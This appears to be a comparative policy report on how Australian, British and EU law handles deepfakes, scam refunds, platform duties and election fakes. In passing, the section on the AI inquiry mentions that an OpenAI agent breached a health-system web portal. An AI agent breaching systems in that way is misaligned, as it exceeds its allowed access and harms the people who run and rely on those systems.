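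That reasoning is sound, and similar incentives under the SPF will probably lead platforms to suspend some honest advertisements. Wells replied that the provisions on hatred of women target material that pushes violence and harassment at children, and people can still express opinions about feminism. Her assurance helps only if the legal definitions are as narrow as her description. The bill excluded some material from its definitions of harm, and the Senate committee examined how those exclusions would apply to public health, public interest and religious material.

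Rules against sexual deepfakes are among the easiest to defend against this criticism. A fake nude of a real person who did not consent contributes almost nothing to public debate, and whether the person consented is a much clearer question than whether a political post is harmful. A cautious platform might still remove consensual images, art or sex education, because an automated filter can't tell from an image alone whether an adult agreed to appear in it. An appeal to a human reviewer would correct many of these errors at a modest cost. Controls on the tools themselves raise fewer difficulties, because a chatbot that refuses to make a fake nude of a stranger does not remove anything people have posted.

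Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argue in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that the bill's enforcement powers threaten encryption. People share sexual deepfakes in encrypted chats, but a messaging company cannot read those chats without weakening everyone's privacy. If eSafety accepts that scanning private messages is not reasonably practicable, the duty will have limited effect in those chats, though messaging companies could still act on user reports and metadata.

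The Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, told the Prime Minister that the laws did not go far enough to keep Australians safe. The November amendments addressed part of this criticism by adding the right to sue and raising the fines. Afterwards the institute's director of corporate regulation, Josh Bornstein, called the law a landmark. Johnson and Ambrose had warned in October that private claims would lead to frivolous lawsuits. That risk seems modest for deepfake claims if victims must prove a breach, a recognised injury and a connection between them, though these requirements may well defeat more genuine claims than frivolous ones.

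The duty's start date is a better reason to doubt how much protection it offers. Until late 2027, a company that adds an image generator to a popular product will face the older codes and removal notices, which were of limited use against Grok. Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, so the duty could last only a short time. Companies that expect a repeal may do the minimum, and courts may not have ruled on what "reasonably practicable" means for an AI image tool before the election.

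## Deepfakes of voices, faces and politicians outside the sexual-abuse laws

The eSafety Commissioner can order a website to remove a fake nude of a teacher, but may have no power over a fake video of the same teacher dancing drunk in a classroom. According to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026), eSafety told a parliamentary inquiry into AI in October 2026 that a face swap, fake dance video or harmful meme can cause deep distress, but that it "may be unable to seek its removal" if the material falls below the threshold for a complaint. That threshold is high for adults, because the material must be menacing, harassing or offensive, and a reasonable person must think its maker probably intended serious harm.

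The teacher can still ask the platform to take the video down. If it refuses, she will probably have to go to court.

### Defamation, consumer law and privacy

| Claim | What the person must prove | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defamation | Someone published the deepfake to at least one other person, viewers could identify its subject, and it damaged the subject's reputation (seriously, in most states) | Damages, sometimes an injunction |
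| Misleading conduct | The maker acted in trade or commerce, and the deepfake was likely to mislead people; for damages, it also caused a loss | Injunction, damages |
| Serious invasion of privacy | The maker intentionally or recklessly intruded on the person's seclusion or misused information about them; the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy; the invasion was serious; and no competing public interest outweighed their privacy | Damages, injunction, apology or correction |

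Defamation law works best against a deepfake that viewers believe. It presumes that a damaging statement is false, so the teacher would not have to prove that she never danced drunk in class. But in 1995 two actors from the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* lost a British case over newspaper pictures that put their faces on near-naked bodies, because anyone who read the whole article would have learned that the pictures were fake. Australian courts also judge a publication as a whole, so a prominent "AI-generated" label could defeat a claim even if the video humiliates its subject.

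Suing for defamation is also slow. The teacher must generally send the publisher a formal notice and allow 28 days for an offer to make amends before she sues. She usually has only a year from publication to start the case, and courts are reluctant to order the removal of material before a trial.

Consumer law bans misleading conduct in trade or commerce, so it can be used against fake endorsements. In 1989 the actor Paul Hogan won a case over a shoe advertisement that imitated a scene from *Crocodile Dundee*, because viewers might have thought he had a commercial arrangement with the shoe company. A cloned voice in a radio ad could mislead listeners in the same way. The ACCC relies on this law in its case against Meta over fake celebrity endorsements. But a student who makes a fake video of a teacher is not acting in trade or commerce, and a political party attacking an opponent usually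 isn't either.

Australia had no generally recognised right to sue over an invasion of privacy until 10 June 2025, when a statutory tort (a civil wrong created by Parliament) began, according to the lawyers Leder and Ferrali. Mondaq's *Statutory tort for serious invasion of privacy* sets out its elements and notes that a person can sue without proving damage. This helps people who suffer distress but no financial loss.

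How far the tort covers deepfakes is uncertain. McDonald's *NSW privacy law and the new tort of serious invasion of privacy* includes them among the current problems it may apply to. A fake recording of the teacher's cloned voice discussing a serious illness looks like a strong case, because health is private and the tort can cover false information. The dancing video is a weaker case, because if its maker used a photo from the school's public website, a court might doubt that the teacher had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The tort also exempts people under 18, so she could not use it against a 16-year-old student.

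The first published judgment under the tort, *Kurraba Group v Williams*, did not involve a deepfake, but it shows how quickly a court can act. Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025) reports that the case concerned an alleged campaign of extortion and wedding photos published online. In October 2025 a New South Wales judge made urgent temporary orders, partly on privacy grounds. According to the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2025), the orders gave the defendant two days to take all steps to remove the material and banned the defendant from publishing it again or encouraging others to do so.

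Those orders were useful because the court knew whom to order. When the maker is anonymous, a court can require a platform to hand over account details, but the details may lead only to a disposable email address. A maker overseas may ignore the judgment, as Antonio Rotondo ignored eSafety's removal notice while he was in the Philippines. An Australian defamation judgment is especially hard to enforce in the United States, because courts there must refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech.

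The platform is easier to find than the maker. In New South Wales and Victoria, a platform has a defence to defamation if it offers an accessible way to complain and takes reasonable steps to block the material within seven days of a complaint. Someone who wins against the maker can also ask the court to order the platform to remove the material, even though the platform was not a party to the case. For many victims, that order would be more useful than damages they have no realistic chance of collecting.

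### The "My Face, My Rights" bill

Independent senator David Pocock proposed a more direct remedy on 24 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025*, the bill covers realistic images, audio and video generated or altered by technology to falsely depict an Australian's face, voice or other attributes. The main question would be whether the person consented. The teacher would not have to show that anyone believed the dancing video or that its maker used private information.

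The first part of the bill would let the eSafety Commissioner order the removal of deepfakes. People who post them without consent or ignore a removal notice could face civil penalties, according to David Pocock's *New bill to protect identity in deepfake future*. The second part would create a tort of wrongful use or disclosure of deepfake material, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Bill to allow victims of AI deepfakes to sue for emotional damages*.

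The removal power would probably help more people than the tort, because it does not depend on finding the maker. It could have helped Stephen Koukoulas, the economist whose complaints to Meta about fake videos of himself were unsuccessful. Crivellaro reports in *'I own my face'* that Pocock had scams and disinformation in mind as well as personal abuse.

The breadth of the definition is also the bill's main difficulty. A realistic video that mocks the Prime Minister is a deepfake made without consent, and a removal power that covered it would restrict political satire. A narrower law could exempt satire that no reasonable viewer would mistake for real footage, but a clip that is obviously a joke on a comedian's page may look genuine once someone reposts it without context.

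The bill does not appear to have become law. Digital Policy Alert still listed it as under deliberation in mid-2026, and eSafety told the inquiry in October that it lacked this power. Private senators' bills seldom pass without government support.

The idea may have better prospects than the bill. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published the inquiry's final report in November 2026. Lynette Owens of the technology company TrendLife welcomed the report's recognition that people need a greater say when AI-generated content imitates their appearance or voice, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*.

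### Politicians and elections

Australia has no federal ban on election deepfakes. On 14 October 2026, a member of the AI committee asked the Australian Electoral Commissioner, Jeff Pope, about a hypothetical deepfake of the Prime Minister giving "a bag of cash to someone dodgy". The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reports that the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) had no power to contain such a video. The AEC can stop misleading content only if it concerns how people cast their votes. Pope gave the example of a deepfake in which a senior government figure tells voters that their ballot papers will count only if numbered in a certain way.

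Pope warned that the more judgments the AEC has to make, the more people may challenge its impartiality. That is a good reason not to make it decide mid-campaign whether a politician is corrupt. But whether a video is genuine is a narrower question, and a rule limited to fabricated footage would avoid many of the political judgments that worry him.

Federal law requires paid ads, leaflets and anything from a party or candidate to name whoever authorised them if their dominant purpose is to influence votes, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Review of the Commonwealth Electoral (Authorisation of Voter Communication) Determination 2021* (2026). These rules applied at the 2025 federal election. In SBS's *Why you could see deepfake ads*, published before that election, Greens senator David Shoebridge pointed out that a deepfake of the Prime Minister or opposition leader would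 be legal if its publisher properly authorised it. An unpaid video that an ordinary person posts from an anonymous account needs no authorisation.

The AEC is considering whether to require labels on deepfakes and took submissions until 12 October. Pope also raised the idea with the committee. But the Commissioner's existing power covers only how authorisation statements are set out and exemptions from them. Labels required under that power would appear on official party advertising, where voters can already see who is responsible, but not on anonymous videos.

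A broader federal rule would need an Act. The *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* would cover materially misleading electoral content, including deepfakes, and require a statement on material created or modified with digital technology. It reached the Senate in July 2025, but Pope's account of his powers suggests it had not become law by October 2026.

South Australia has a stricter rule. Section 115B of its Electoral Act prohibits artificially generated election ads unless they carry a clear label and the people shown have consented, according to the Electoral Commission of South Australia. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for an organisation. Few politicians would consent to appear in an opponent's attack ad, so the law effectively bans most deepfakes of opponents, even labelled ones. A well-funded campaign could still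 accept a $10,000 fine if it thought a deepfake would win votes.

The ban was in force by October 2025 (South Australian Attorney-General's Department, *Robocalls, AI ads banned under electoral reforms*, 2025), in time for the state election in March 2026. The polling-day complaints that *SA election 2026* (Cove, 2026) describes were about pre-filled how-to-vote material allegedly handed out by One Nation volunteers, not deepfakes. No one appears to have been penalised under section 115B after the election. The ban may have discouraged deepfakes, but polls also predicted a landslide, so the parties may have seen little to gain from them.

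Parties elsewhere have used AI freely. The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) describes a Victorian Liberal campaign of deepfake ads based on rumours that the Labor premier, Ben Carroll, napped during the workday. Labor published a Halloween-themed ad in which the Liberal and One Nation leaders supposedly threatened to "Americanise" health care. In Tasmania, a Liberal minister posted an AI-generated scene of a child mourning a cancelled nativity play. After critics objected that the scene was invented, he posted a deepfake of himself playing basketball. The Australia Institute, which published the article, campaigns for laws against misleading political ads, but the examples suggest that established parties, as well as anonymous troublemakers, will use deepfakes when the law allows them.

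Laws against false political advertising only partly address political deepfakes. The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026) reports that South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) have such laws, and that South Australia's has operated for 40 years. Yet the Canberra Liberals used a deepfake of the ACT's Labor chief minister in a 2024 election ad. These laws cover misleading factual claims, so a party can still use a fake voice or face to express an opinion. In New South Wales, more than 31,500 people signed a petition for such a law, but The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reports that neither major party committed to one.

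Any ban must also comply with the freedom of political communication that the High Court has held is implied in the Constitution. A law may restrict that freedom only for a legitimate purpose and in a proportionate way. Pope warned that a complete ban on deepfakes might breach it. South Australia's consent requirement looks more vulnerable than its labelling requirement, because it lets the target of satire veto it. With a label, the message can still circulate and voters know what they are watching.

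### Voluntary labels and the new AI inquiry

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary labels. In October 2024 a Senate committee recommended voluntary codes on watermarking and "credentialling" AI content before the next federal election, and a review of stronger measures against political deepfakes (reproduced in *Fakes*, 2024). The government tabled its response on 1 April 2026, almost a year after that election (Australian Government, 2026). The response cites a voluntary December 2025 guide, *Being Clear About AI-Generated Content*, which advises businesses on how to tell users that AI generated or modified something.

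The National AI Plan, also released in December 2025, similarly made existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI's risks, whereas in 2024 the government had proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. Existing laws already apply to new technology, as consumer law does to a fake endorsement, but relying on them does not close the gaps that affect the teacher in the dancing video.

The government has since moved towards regulating AI. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the Prime Minister announced mandatory AI safety and security protections on 10 November 2026, and that the AI committee's final report supported a dedicated regulator. None of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law yet. Such a regulator may not focus on deepfake labels first. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*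 (2026) reports that the committee's early advice, given in October after an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the health system, recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies.

### How watermarks and provenance records work

Unlike the European Union, Australia does not require AI companies to mark their output. One way to mark it is with a watermark, a hidden pattern that the AI system builds into an image, recording or text. An image generator, for example, can adjust many pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and a detector built for the pattern can test for those adjustments. The pattern may survive compression or cropping, but heavy editing or a second AI model can destroy it. Someone running an open AI model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off. A detector for one company's watermark will also miss fakes from another company's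 system.

A provenance record is a signed history attached to a file. A camera or editing program records how it made the file, calculates a digital fingerprint of the contents and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the contents without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. Records that follow C2PA, the best-known standard, are known as Content Credentials.

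The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot does not copy it and some platforms remove it when users upload a file. It also cannot prove that a scene really happened, because a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a deepfake playing on a television.

Neither method helps much when a parent hears a daughter's cloned voice on the phone. An ordinary call carries no provenance record, and the parent has no watermark detector. A missing mark also proves little, because many genuine recordings have none. If voters learn to distrust unmarked footage, a politician caught in a real recording will find it easier to call it a deepfake.

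## The United Kingdom: bank reimbursement, platform duties and deepfake offences

Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms in the United Kingdom have had to refund victims of most authorised payment scams, even if the firms' own controls worked properly. Platforms and phone companies, through which most of these scams reach their victims, contribute nothing to the refunds. In Australia, a victim will generally have to show that a business breached a duty before anyone owes them compensation.

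### How the refund rule works

Parliament ordered the rule in 2023 and left the details to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees the networks that move money between banks. The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains that the rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses who were deceived about whom they were paying or what the payment was for. The money must move between UK accounts through Faster Payments, which carries most British bank transfers, or CHAPS, which people use for some large purchases.

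These conditions leave out some common scams. Victims have no right to a refund if they pay an overseas account, or if they send money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then pay the scammer in cryptocurrency. But a victim who first moves money to their own account at a second bank is still covered if the next transfer goes to a scammer's UK account. The rule also excludes disputes with genuine traders over goods that are faulty or never arrive.

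The victim deals only with their own bank, which alone decides the claim. The bank must notify the receiving bank within two hours of the report. It has five business days to pay and can pause this deadline while it waits for information, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day. After refunding the victim, it can collect half the money from the receiving bank. Australian consumer groups fear that victims will have to chase several businesses for their shares of the compensation. The British rule avoids this by making the banks split the cost after the victim is paid.

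Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it shortly before the rule began. Its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) describes persistent concerns that large refunds could threaten some firms' solvency and put off investors. Few claims exceed the lower limit, but those that do may involve someone's life savings. At about two Australian dollars to the pound, £85,000 is $170,000, far below the $1,263,000 limit that AFCA proposes. A person who lost $500,000 could therefore recover more in Australia if a business was at fault.

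A bank can also deduct an excess of up to £100. According to City AM's *UK launches world-first bank transfer fraud refund scheme* (2024), nearly a third of cases in 2023 involved less than £100, so a bank that applies the full excess owes those victims nothing. Australia's Treasury, by contrast, has proposed automatic refunds only for losses below $3,000.

There are two exceptions to the duty to refund. One is for customers who are themselves committing fraud, for example by inventing a scam. The other is for gross negligence, which means a significant degree of carelessness and is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. A bank can rely on it only if the customer, through gross negligence, did one of the following:

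- ignored a specific warning about the payment from the bank or an authority such as the police
- failed to report the scam promptly, or reported it more than 13 months after the last payment
- failed to answer the bank's reasonable questions about the claim
- refused to report the scam to the police or let the bank do so

The bank must prove this and cannot use its contract to shift the burden of proof to the customer. It also cannot apply the gross negligence exception or the excess to a vulnerable customer, meaning someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Banks must assess vulnerability case by case, so old age or illness does not automatically make a customer vulnerable.

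A customer who disagrees with the result can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, Britain's counterpart to AFCA. If the ombudsman orders a refund, the customer's bank has to pay all of it, because the receiving bank doesn't have to contribute to refunds made after the claim is closed. This gives banks a reason not to reject doubtful claims too quickly.

### Joan's $80,000 in Britain

Joan, the retiree in the invented Australian case, sent $80,000, or £40,000 at the same round exchange rate, from Bank A to a mule account at Bank B. In the table, both accounts are assumed to be in the UK, the money cannot be recovered and Joan is not classed as vulnerable.

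| Bank A's decision | Bank A pays | Bank B pays | Platform and phone company pay | Joan bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund, less the full excess | £19,950 | £19,950 | £0 | £100 |
| Refund without an excess | £20,050 | £19,950 | £0 | £0 |
| Refusal, with gross negligence proved | £0 | £0 | £0 | £40,000 |

Bank A bears slightly more in the second case because the banks calculate the split as if it had deducted the £100.

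The third outcome is unlikely. Bank A warned Joan clearly about fake investment funds, but under the British rule a warning counts only if it clearly assesses how likely the particular payment is to be a scam. Even then, Bank A would have to prove that Joan was grossly negligent in ignoring it. In Australia, the same warning could more easily reduce the amount she recovers.

The British result is far better for Joan and much simpler to reach, but it is not obviously fairer to the businesses. Bank A pays half even though it warned her, and Bank B would pay the same amount whether it had ignored ten reports about the mule account or had no reason to suspect it. The platform pays nothing, even if it never checked the advertiser.

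### How much victims get back

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams, in the 18 months to 31 March 2026. They closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. Refunds averaged roughly £1,050 per eligible claim, or about $2,100, so many British refunds would fall below the proposed Australian threshold of $3,000.

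The 88% figure excludes claims that firms decide are not covered. Victims made about 438,300 claims in that period, and firms treated 301,500 as eligible. Some of the rest were presumably disputes with legitimate traders, but others were scams that the rule does not cover. The figure also excludes cases where the victim and the scammer had accounts at the same firm.

Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compared refunds with all confirmed losses from authorised payment scams within the UK, including many that the rule does not cover. By this measure, the share refunded rose from 54% before the rule to 65% afterwards. Frontier's measure is more useful for judging how much difference the rule made, but the PSR's figure is a better guide to what a victim with an eligible claim can expect.

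The increase was only 11 percentage points partly because many large British banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code. Members of that code returned 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17% across most other firms. Australian banks have historically paid very little compensation, so a similar rule would probably make a much larger difference to victims there, and cost the banks more.

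Refunds in Britain still depend heavily on the victim's bank. Frontier found that individual firms returned between 21% and 94% of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception. Firms classed the customer as vulnerable in 2% to 38% of claims, a gap that differences in their customers could explain in part, but hardly in full.

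### Carelessness, false claims and payment delays

The PSR found no sign that the prospect of a refund made people much less careful with their money. In the first 18 months, firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of caution, and the share fell to 2% in early 2026.

Rejections are a weak measure of carelessness, however, because a bank must prove gross negligence to reject a claim, and firms told Frontier that this was difficult even when they thought a customer had been reckless. A survey from January 2025 is more persuasive, as only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, and people cannot become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. This supports the Australian minister Daniel Mulino's doubt that refunds would make people "blasé", but the effect could still appear if awareness grows.

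Confirmed false claims are rare too. Firms rejected 0.2% of claims, or 0.5% of the money claimed, because they found that the customer was committing fraud. A few firms suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to reject them. The true rate must be higher than 0.2%, since some false claims succeed, but nothing so far suggests that there are many.

Firms interrupted more payments, but they concentrated on riskier ones, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges or overseas accounts, and the use of Faster Payments kept growing. Frontier did not estimate what the delays cost honest customers. Before the rule began, the PSR predicted a cost of £6 million to £25 million a year, and there is still no measurement to compare with this.

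The rule seems to have changed banks' behaviour more than their customers'. Before it, a bank that held a scammer's account generally paid nothing. Frontier ranked firms by how much scam money they had received relative to all incoming payments. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest cut theirs by more than 23%. Extreme figures tend to move back towards the average anyway, so the rule cannot explain the whole difference. But firms told Frontier that the rule had led them to strengthen their checks or to do so sooner. This is some of the best available evidence for making the receiving bank share the loss.

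The extra fraud controls and administration cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Their total refund bill did not change, because the share refunded rose while the value of scams, by Frontier's estimate, fell. Most firms could absorb the cost, but one firm's refund bill grew by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue.

Frontier concluded that the benefits probably exceeded the costs, by £17 million to £29 million a year on its main estimate. If the rule also caused all the growth in scams paid to overseas accounts, the result would range from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million, even after adding an allowance for scams not yet reported. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that first-year data misses many romance and investment scams, and its own figures show losses from authorised payment scams rising by 22% in the first half of 2026,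 according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

### Planned changes and a new regulator

The limit, the excess and the equal split stayed the same in 2026. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December and a decision for May 2027, with any changes to follow within six months. The consultation is due to cover claims that banks cannot resolve within 35 business days, and "returns from investment", which presumably means the small payouts that scammers use to make a fake fund look real. The regulator may also issue clearer guidance on customer caution, which could reduce the differences between banks.

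The 13-month deadline may matter more to investment victims. Frontier cites figures from Refundee, a company that represents scam victims, suggesting that investors take up to 18 months on average to report a scam. Refundee's 594 cases may not be typical, but if they are roughly representative, many investors will discover the fraud after their right to a refund has expired. The PSR discussed the deadline with industry and consumer groups over the summer but has not committed to changing it.

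The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, will probably put any changes into effect, because the government plans to abolish the PSR and transfer its work to the FCA. In April, HM Treasury's *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026) responded to a consultation on the merger. The necessary legislation, UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), started in the House of Lords in the 2026–27 session.

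The PSR's managing director, David Geale, told MPs he did not expect abolition before the first quarter of 2027, according to City AM's *Payments watchdog won’t be abolished ‘any earlier than 2027’* (2026). Some staff have already moved. Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) reports that the bill preserves the substance and scope of the PSR's functions, so the merger should not by itself remove anyone's right to a refund. The merger could still delay the planned changes if the handover coincides with the May decision.

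### What platforms and phone companies must do

PSR figures cited by Frontier show where British scams begin:

| Starting point | Share of scams | Share of money lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online platforms | 69% | 30% |
| Calls and texts | 12% | 31% |

Many small scams, such as fake sales, start on platforms, while calls and texts lead to fewer but larger losses. Platforms, calls and texts together account for about four-fifths of scams and three-fifths of the money lost. But under the refund rule, neither Bank A nor Bank B can recover anything from the platform or phone company that put the scammer in touch with Joan.

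Some of Frontier's interviewees argued that this leaves the wrong businesses with the strongest reason to act. Frontier was not asked to compare the rule with alternatives, so its evaluation cannot show whether they are right. But nothing in its results suggests that banks should pay less. If anything, the evidence that receiving banks responded to liability is a reason to try making platforms liable too.

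The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has no power to impose that liability. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, it called on technology and phone companies to help tackle fraud and promised to publish data on which platforms scammers use most by the end of 2026. Publishing the data may achieve little by itself. When the PSR published similar comparisons of banks, Frontier found that they helped banks judge their own performance but had little direct effect on their fraud prevention.

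Platforms have duties under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces. Since March 2025, services that carry users' posts have had to assess the risk of fraud, take proportionate measures against it and remove fraudulent posts quickly once they know about them. The maximum fine is the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. Like penalties under the SPF, the fines do not go to victims, and the Act gives Joan no equivalent of an AFCA complaint that could make a platform compensate her.

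The Act has separate duties for paid advertisements like the one Joan saw. The largest social media platforms and search engines will have to use proportionate systems to stop people from seeing fraudulent ads, and remove any that get through. Before Ofcom can enforce these duties, it must publish a register of the services they cover and complete a code of practice. It planned to publish the register in summer 2025, but postponed it after the foundation that runs Wikipedia challenged the rules on which services belong in the top category. Its revised target was July 2026, which made 2027 the earliest realistic start for the advertising duties. Australia's SPF could therefore bind platforms on scam ads before the British law does, although Britain legislated more than a year earlier.

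Voluntary agreements cover some of the gap. Twelve technology companies, including Amazon, Google, TikTok and Meta, signed the government's Online Fraud Charter in November 2023. They promised to verify new advertisers and remove fraudulent content promptly. Match Group, which owns Tinder, also signed and agreed to let users prove their identity. Australia's SPF, by contrast, imposes no duties on dating apps.

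The main mobile networks made similar promises in a November 2025 charter, agreeing to upgrade their systems within a year so that foreign call centres could no longer display false British numbers. Breaking either charter may embarrass a company, but neither charter imposes fines or gives victims a right to compensation.

### Sexual deepfakes and nudify tools

British law on sexual deepfakes applies earlier than Australian federal law does, from the moment someone makes or requests the image. Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, unless the maker reasonably believes they consent. Prosecutors need not prove that the maker wanted to cause distress or planned to share the image. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created this offence and another for requesting such an image, which applies even if nobody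 makes it.

The Melbourne man who ran a colleague's photo through a nudify app would therefore have committed an offence in Manchester before showing anyone the result. Someone who paid a stranger on a forum to do it would also be guilty. The British offence does not cover a cloned voice without a picture, but the New South Wales law can.

The penalties are lighter than in Australia. Creating an image carries up to six months in prison. Sharing a real or fake intimate image has been a separate offence since January 2024. It carries up to two years if the person shared the image to cause distress or for sexual gratification. The Australian federal maximum for sharing starts at six years.

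These offences apply to people who use nudify tools, but not to those who develop them. In December 2025 the government announced a ban on creating or supplying such tools, which it chose to introduce through the Crime and Policing Bill. A supply offence should deter British developers and anyone who sells access to a tool in Britain, but it is less likely to deter anonymous developers overseas.

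Ofcom has had to approach these services indirectly. In November 2025 it fined the company behind one nudify site £50,000 for failing to check that visitors were adults. An age check keeps children off the site but does not protect the women whose photos adults upload.

The duties on illegal content suit large platforms better. In January 2026, at about the same time as eSafety, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the images of undressed people that Grok was publishing. Sharing intimate images without consent is one of the crimes that platforms must guard against under the Online Safety Act, so Ofcom can examine how X dealt with the images without having to show that Grok was designed as a nudify tool.

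## The European Union: refunds, platform liability and labelling

The European Union is about to adopt the Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in all 27 member states. Under the regulation, a scam victim's right to a refund will depend on whom the scammer impersonated. If the scammer posed as the victim's own bank, the bank will have to return the money. Victims of a scammer posing as an investment fund will usually bear the loss unless a bank failed in its own duties.

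### Adoption and start date

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on the Regulation in November 2025. The Council adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December and that the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The Regulation is not yet law, but Parliament looks unlikely to reject it.

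The Regulation will enter into force 20 days after its official publication. PwC Legal reports that most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the rules on checking payees' names after 27 months. If publication comes in January 2027, most of the Regulation will apply from about November 2028 and the name-check rules from about May 2029. By then, most of Australia's SPF duties should have been in force for well over a year.

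### When the scammer poses as the bank

The refund right is in Article 59 of the agreed text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026). It covers consumers who make a payment because someone pretended to be their bank, or another payment firm they use, through "communication channels attributed to" that firm. A call from a faked bank number or a text that appears under the bank's name would qualify.

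A call from an ordinary mobile number might not qualify for a refund, even if the caller used a cloned voice of the victim's branch manager, because the bank could argue that nobody would think the number was the bank's. The refund right therefore depends more on the phone number than on how convincing the voice was.

The victim must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal in writing. Article 59 sets no maximum and no excess, whereas British banks can cap refunds at £85,000 and deduct up to £100. Victims also have longer to claim, with a limit of 18 months after the payment compared with 13 in Britain.

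A bank can refuse a refund if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, but it must prove this. It must first invite the customer to explain what happened, and it cannot treat the customer's silence alone as proof.

The strength of the refund right will depend on how courts interpret the exception for gross negligence. *More protection when making payments*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that consumers have borne most fraud losses because banks often consider them grossly negligent. A&O Shearman's *Combatting payment account fraud* lists examples of gross negligence from an earlier draft of the law, including persuading a bank to lift a block after a fraud alert and following an unfamiliar person's guidance. The second example would describe a large share of scam victims, so the exception could defeat much of the refund right if courts read the final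 law that way.

Parliament originally wanted a wider right. Its 2024 version, in Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), also covered scammers posing as any other relevant public or private body, which could have included the police or a real investment company. The Council of the EU argued in a 2025 draft that refunding every scam would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less vigilant.

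The cost argument has some merit. The vigilance argument is weaker, because British banks refund a much wider range of scams and the Payment Systems Regulator found no sign that customers had become much more careless. It also doesn't explain why the EU limited these refunds to bank impersonation, since a person who trusts a fake police officer is no more careless than one who trusts a fake bank employee. A better justification for the limit is that a bank has some control over its own phone numbers, text names and email addresses, which the Regulation requires it to protect against misuse.

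### When a bank's controls fail

Victims of other scams can still recover their money if a bank's controls failed. Banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number since October 2025, and the Regulation extends this check to other credit transfers. The victim's bank must refund the victim if it doesn't carry out the check properly and the payment goes wrong as a result. It can then recover the money from the receiving bank if that bank caused the failure.

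As in Australia, a name check does not help if the victim ignores the warning or the scammer supplies the mule's real name.

The rule on suspicious payments could help more people because it covers investment and romance scams as well as bank impersonation. A bank must suspend a payment when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it lets the payment through, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. Gross negligence does not remove this protection. The bank must prove that it complied.

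The main difficulty is deciding when a bank has enough reason for suspicion. An unusual payment is not enough by itself, and a bank cannot suspend a payment solely because the name check failed. For an instant transfer, the bank must notify the customer of a refusal within ten seconds of receiving the order, so software will have to make most of these decisions.

Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the Regulation strengthens the duty to monitor transactions and links monitoring failures to refunds. This should make it risky for a bank to avoid suspicion by not looking for fraud.

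A receiving bank must return the money if its reasons to suspect fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". If it releases the money to the scammer instead, the victim bears no loss. If its evidence is weaker, the bank can choose whether to return the money. The "clear and incontrovertible" threshold is much higher than the "reasonable grounds" that trigger duties under Australia's SPF. A bank with three or four complaints about a mule account could argue that they were not incontrovertible.

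Customers will also be able to set their own payment limits. An increase made by phone or in an app will normally take four hours to take effect. This delay may interrupt a scam that relies on panic, though it will not undo weeks of persuasion.

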